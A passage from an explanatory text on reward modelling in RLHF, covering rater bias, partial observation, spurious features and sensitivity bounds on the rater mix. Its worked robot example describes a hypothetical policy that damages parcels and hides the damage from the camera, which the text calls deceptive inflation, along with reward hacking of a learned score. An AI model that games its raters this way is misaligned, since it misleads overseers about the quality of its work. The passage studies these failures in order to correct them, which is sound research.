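If the dataset records who made each comparison, a developer can also model the raters separately. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a correction for each rater, estimated partly from the other raters' data, since a single pooled model may fit an average that matches no actual person. But a rater's identity doesn't show how that person's judgments change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful or distressing work could change what raters reward. If such states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects average out over many labels. But if most raters work under the same strain for months, the effect remains in the average and the reward model learns it. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measured effect.

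### Raters who see only part of what happened

Disagreement is no help if all the raters miss the same thing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of an AI system's behaviour and guess the rest. Let G(s) be the true value of behaviour s, O(s) what the rater sees of it, and B(s′ | O(s)) the rater's belief that s′ is what really happened. Standard training then learns

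G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′,

which is how good the behaviour looks.

Suppose the corridor robot's raters see only one side of each delivered parcel. An intact parcel is worth 1 and a damaged one 0. Careful driving subtracts 0.2 for the extra time it takes, and rotating the parcel to show the camera every side subtracts another 0.3. Trusting raters believe that 90% of parcels that look undamaged from one side are intact, while sceptical raters believe only 40% are.

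| Behaviour | True value | Learned from trusting raters | Learned from sceptical raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful delivery | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Careless delivery, damage turned away from the camera | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Careful delivery, parcel rotated | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With trusting raters, the robot learns to break parcels and hide the damage. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better than the best policy when raters overestimate it more. With sceptical raters, the robot wastes time proving that its parcels are intact. The researchers call this overjustification, because the policy reduces underestimation but also lowers true value. They prove that if O(s) is fixed for each behaviour, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

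A developer who knows what raters believe can try to correct the error. Comparisons of parcels seen from one side give only a weighted average, with 90% weight on the value of an intact parcel and 10% on the value of one with hidden damage. That is one equation with two unknowns. The rotated parcels give the value of an intact parcel separately, so here the developer can solve for both. Without them, many candidates for the true reward would fit the same comparisons, and some would favour hiding the damage.

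The researchers tried this correction in four small simulated cases in which an agent installed software and raters saw only a log. Standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three cases. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the comparisons had not determined the true reward. They gave the method the raters' exact beliefs, which no developer would know. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result, provided the comparisons would determine the reward without those errors.

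### Removing spurious features

Other remedies deal with nuisance variables in the input. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the score from only one. The other part is meant to hold features such as length and flattering phrases. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from this unused part, and training removes from it the information that makes such prediction possible.

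On dialogue data, the method predicted 72.3% of familiar comparisons correctly, against 70.6% for a standard reward model. On other datasets, the figures were 62.3% and 59.7%. A language model trained with the method answered 74.0% of familiar mathematics questions correctly, against 67.8% for one trained with the standard reward model. The researchers also planted a shortcut by adding an agreeable opening phrase to 80% of the preferred answers in training and 20% of the rejected ones. When the phrase no longer indicated the better answer, the planted shortcut lowered accuracy on familiar data by 1.7 points for the method and 11.4 points for the standard model.

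This method addresses spurious features but not missing variables. If two raters with different goals give opposite labels to the same pair of answers, no division of the text can explain the disagreement. Removing a spurious feature could do harm if it is a proxy for a missing one, as the umbrella stand was for the wet floor. The method also receives no information about which predictive features are spurious, so its success with one planted phrase doesn't guarantee success with others.

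The choice of comparisons can help separate a spurious feature from a real one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small navigation and object-finding tasks with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that stops rippling when it stands still, which in successful runs happens at the goal. Their method repeatedly picks the recorded run that would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty and asks a person where it belongs in a single ranking. In a task with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 with the same number of comparisons. Each result averages only five training runs, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method can only choose from recorded runs, so in the water tasks it needs some runs in which the water settles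 away from the goal.

### How far could a different mix of raters move the ranking?

If the developer in the two-group example doesn't know the groups exist, they can't correct the score, but they can bound it. Each comparison gets a weight, which is how common its kind of rater is among users divided by how common that kind is in the data. The developer assumes that every weight lies between 1/Λ and Λ. The weights must also average 1. Like the confounding strength Γ, Λ limits how much a hidden variable can matter, but it applies to the mix of raters rather than the odds of a recorded action.

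The worst case for A gives the highest weight to the 45% of comparisons that B won. A's share of wins then falls to 1 − 0.45Λ, which reaches 50% at Λ = 1.11. Above that value, the data no longer guarantee that A ranks above B. For any pair, the critical value of Λ is 0.5 divided by the losing answer's share of wins, or equivalently (1 + exp(difference))/2, where "difference" is the difference in scores.

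| Share of comparisons that A wins | Difference in scores | Critical value of Λ |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 5 |

In the example, the first group's share falls from 50% to 10%, so the true Λ is 5. At that value, A's share of wins among users could be anywhere from 11% to 91%. The developer would learn far more by recording each rater's group. They would then know that B ranks higher whenever the first group makes up less than 43% of users, and would only need to estimate that share.

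*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how a small change in the mix of comparisons affects a reward model's scores. For a single pair of answers, the change is proportional to the gap between a rater's preference and the model's prediction. In the example, moving 1% of the weight to the second group lowers A's lead by about 0.014. The formula can show which known raters and questions matter most, but it doesn't bound the effect of an unknown group.

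No sensitivity analysis with a bound like Λ appears to have been published for a reward model trained on preferences, although work on worst-case mixtures of raters may contain similar calculations. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, list sensitivity analysis of preference data as an opportunity for future research. An analysis based on Λ would have to assume at least the following:

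- **A target population.** The developer has to decide whose preferences the score should represent.
- **Coverage.** Every relevant kind of rater must appear in the data, since no weight can restore a group that nobody asked.
- **Stable preferences.** Raters of a given kind must judge as the corresponding users would. If strain changed the judgement of every rater, reweighting them would not remove its effect.
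- **A limit on Λ.** Jin and colleagues describe the corresponding limit in their own work as a matter of policymakers' prior beliefs. As with Γ, recorded traits may be a poor guide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted how inconsistent a rater was, though inconsistency is not the same as having different preferences.
- **Adequate observation.** The raters must have seen what mattered. If they all missed the damaged side of a parcel, every reweighting would repeat the mistake.

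Even then, the bound would apply only to pairs of answers like those people compared. A policy that maximises the score can move well beyond them, as the spinning arm did.
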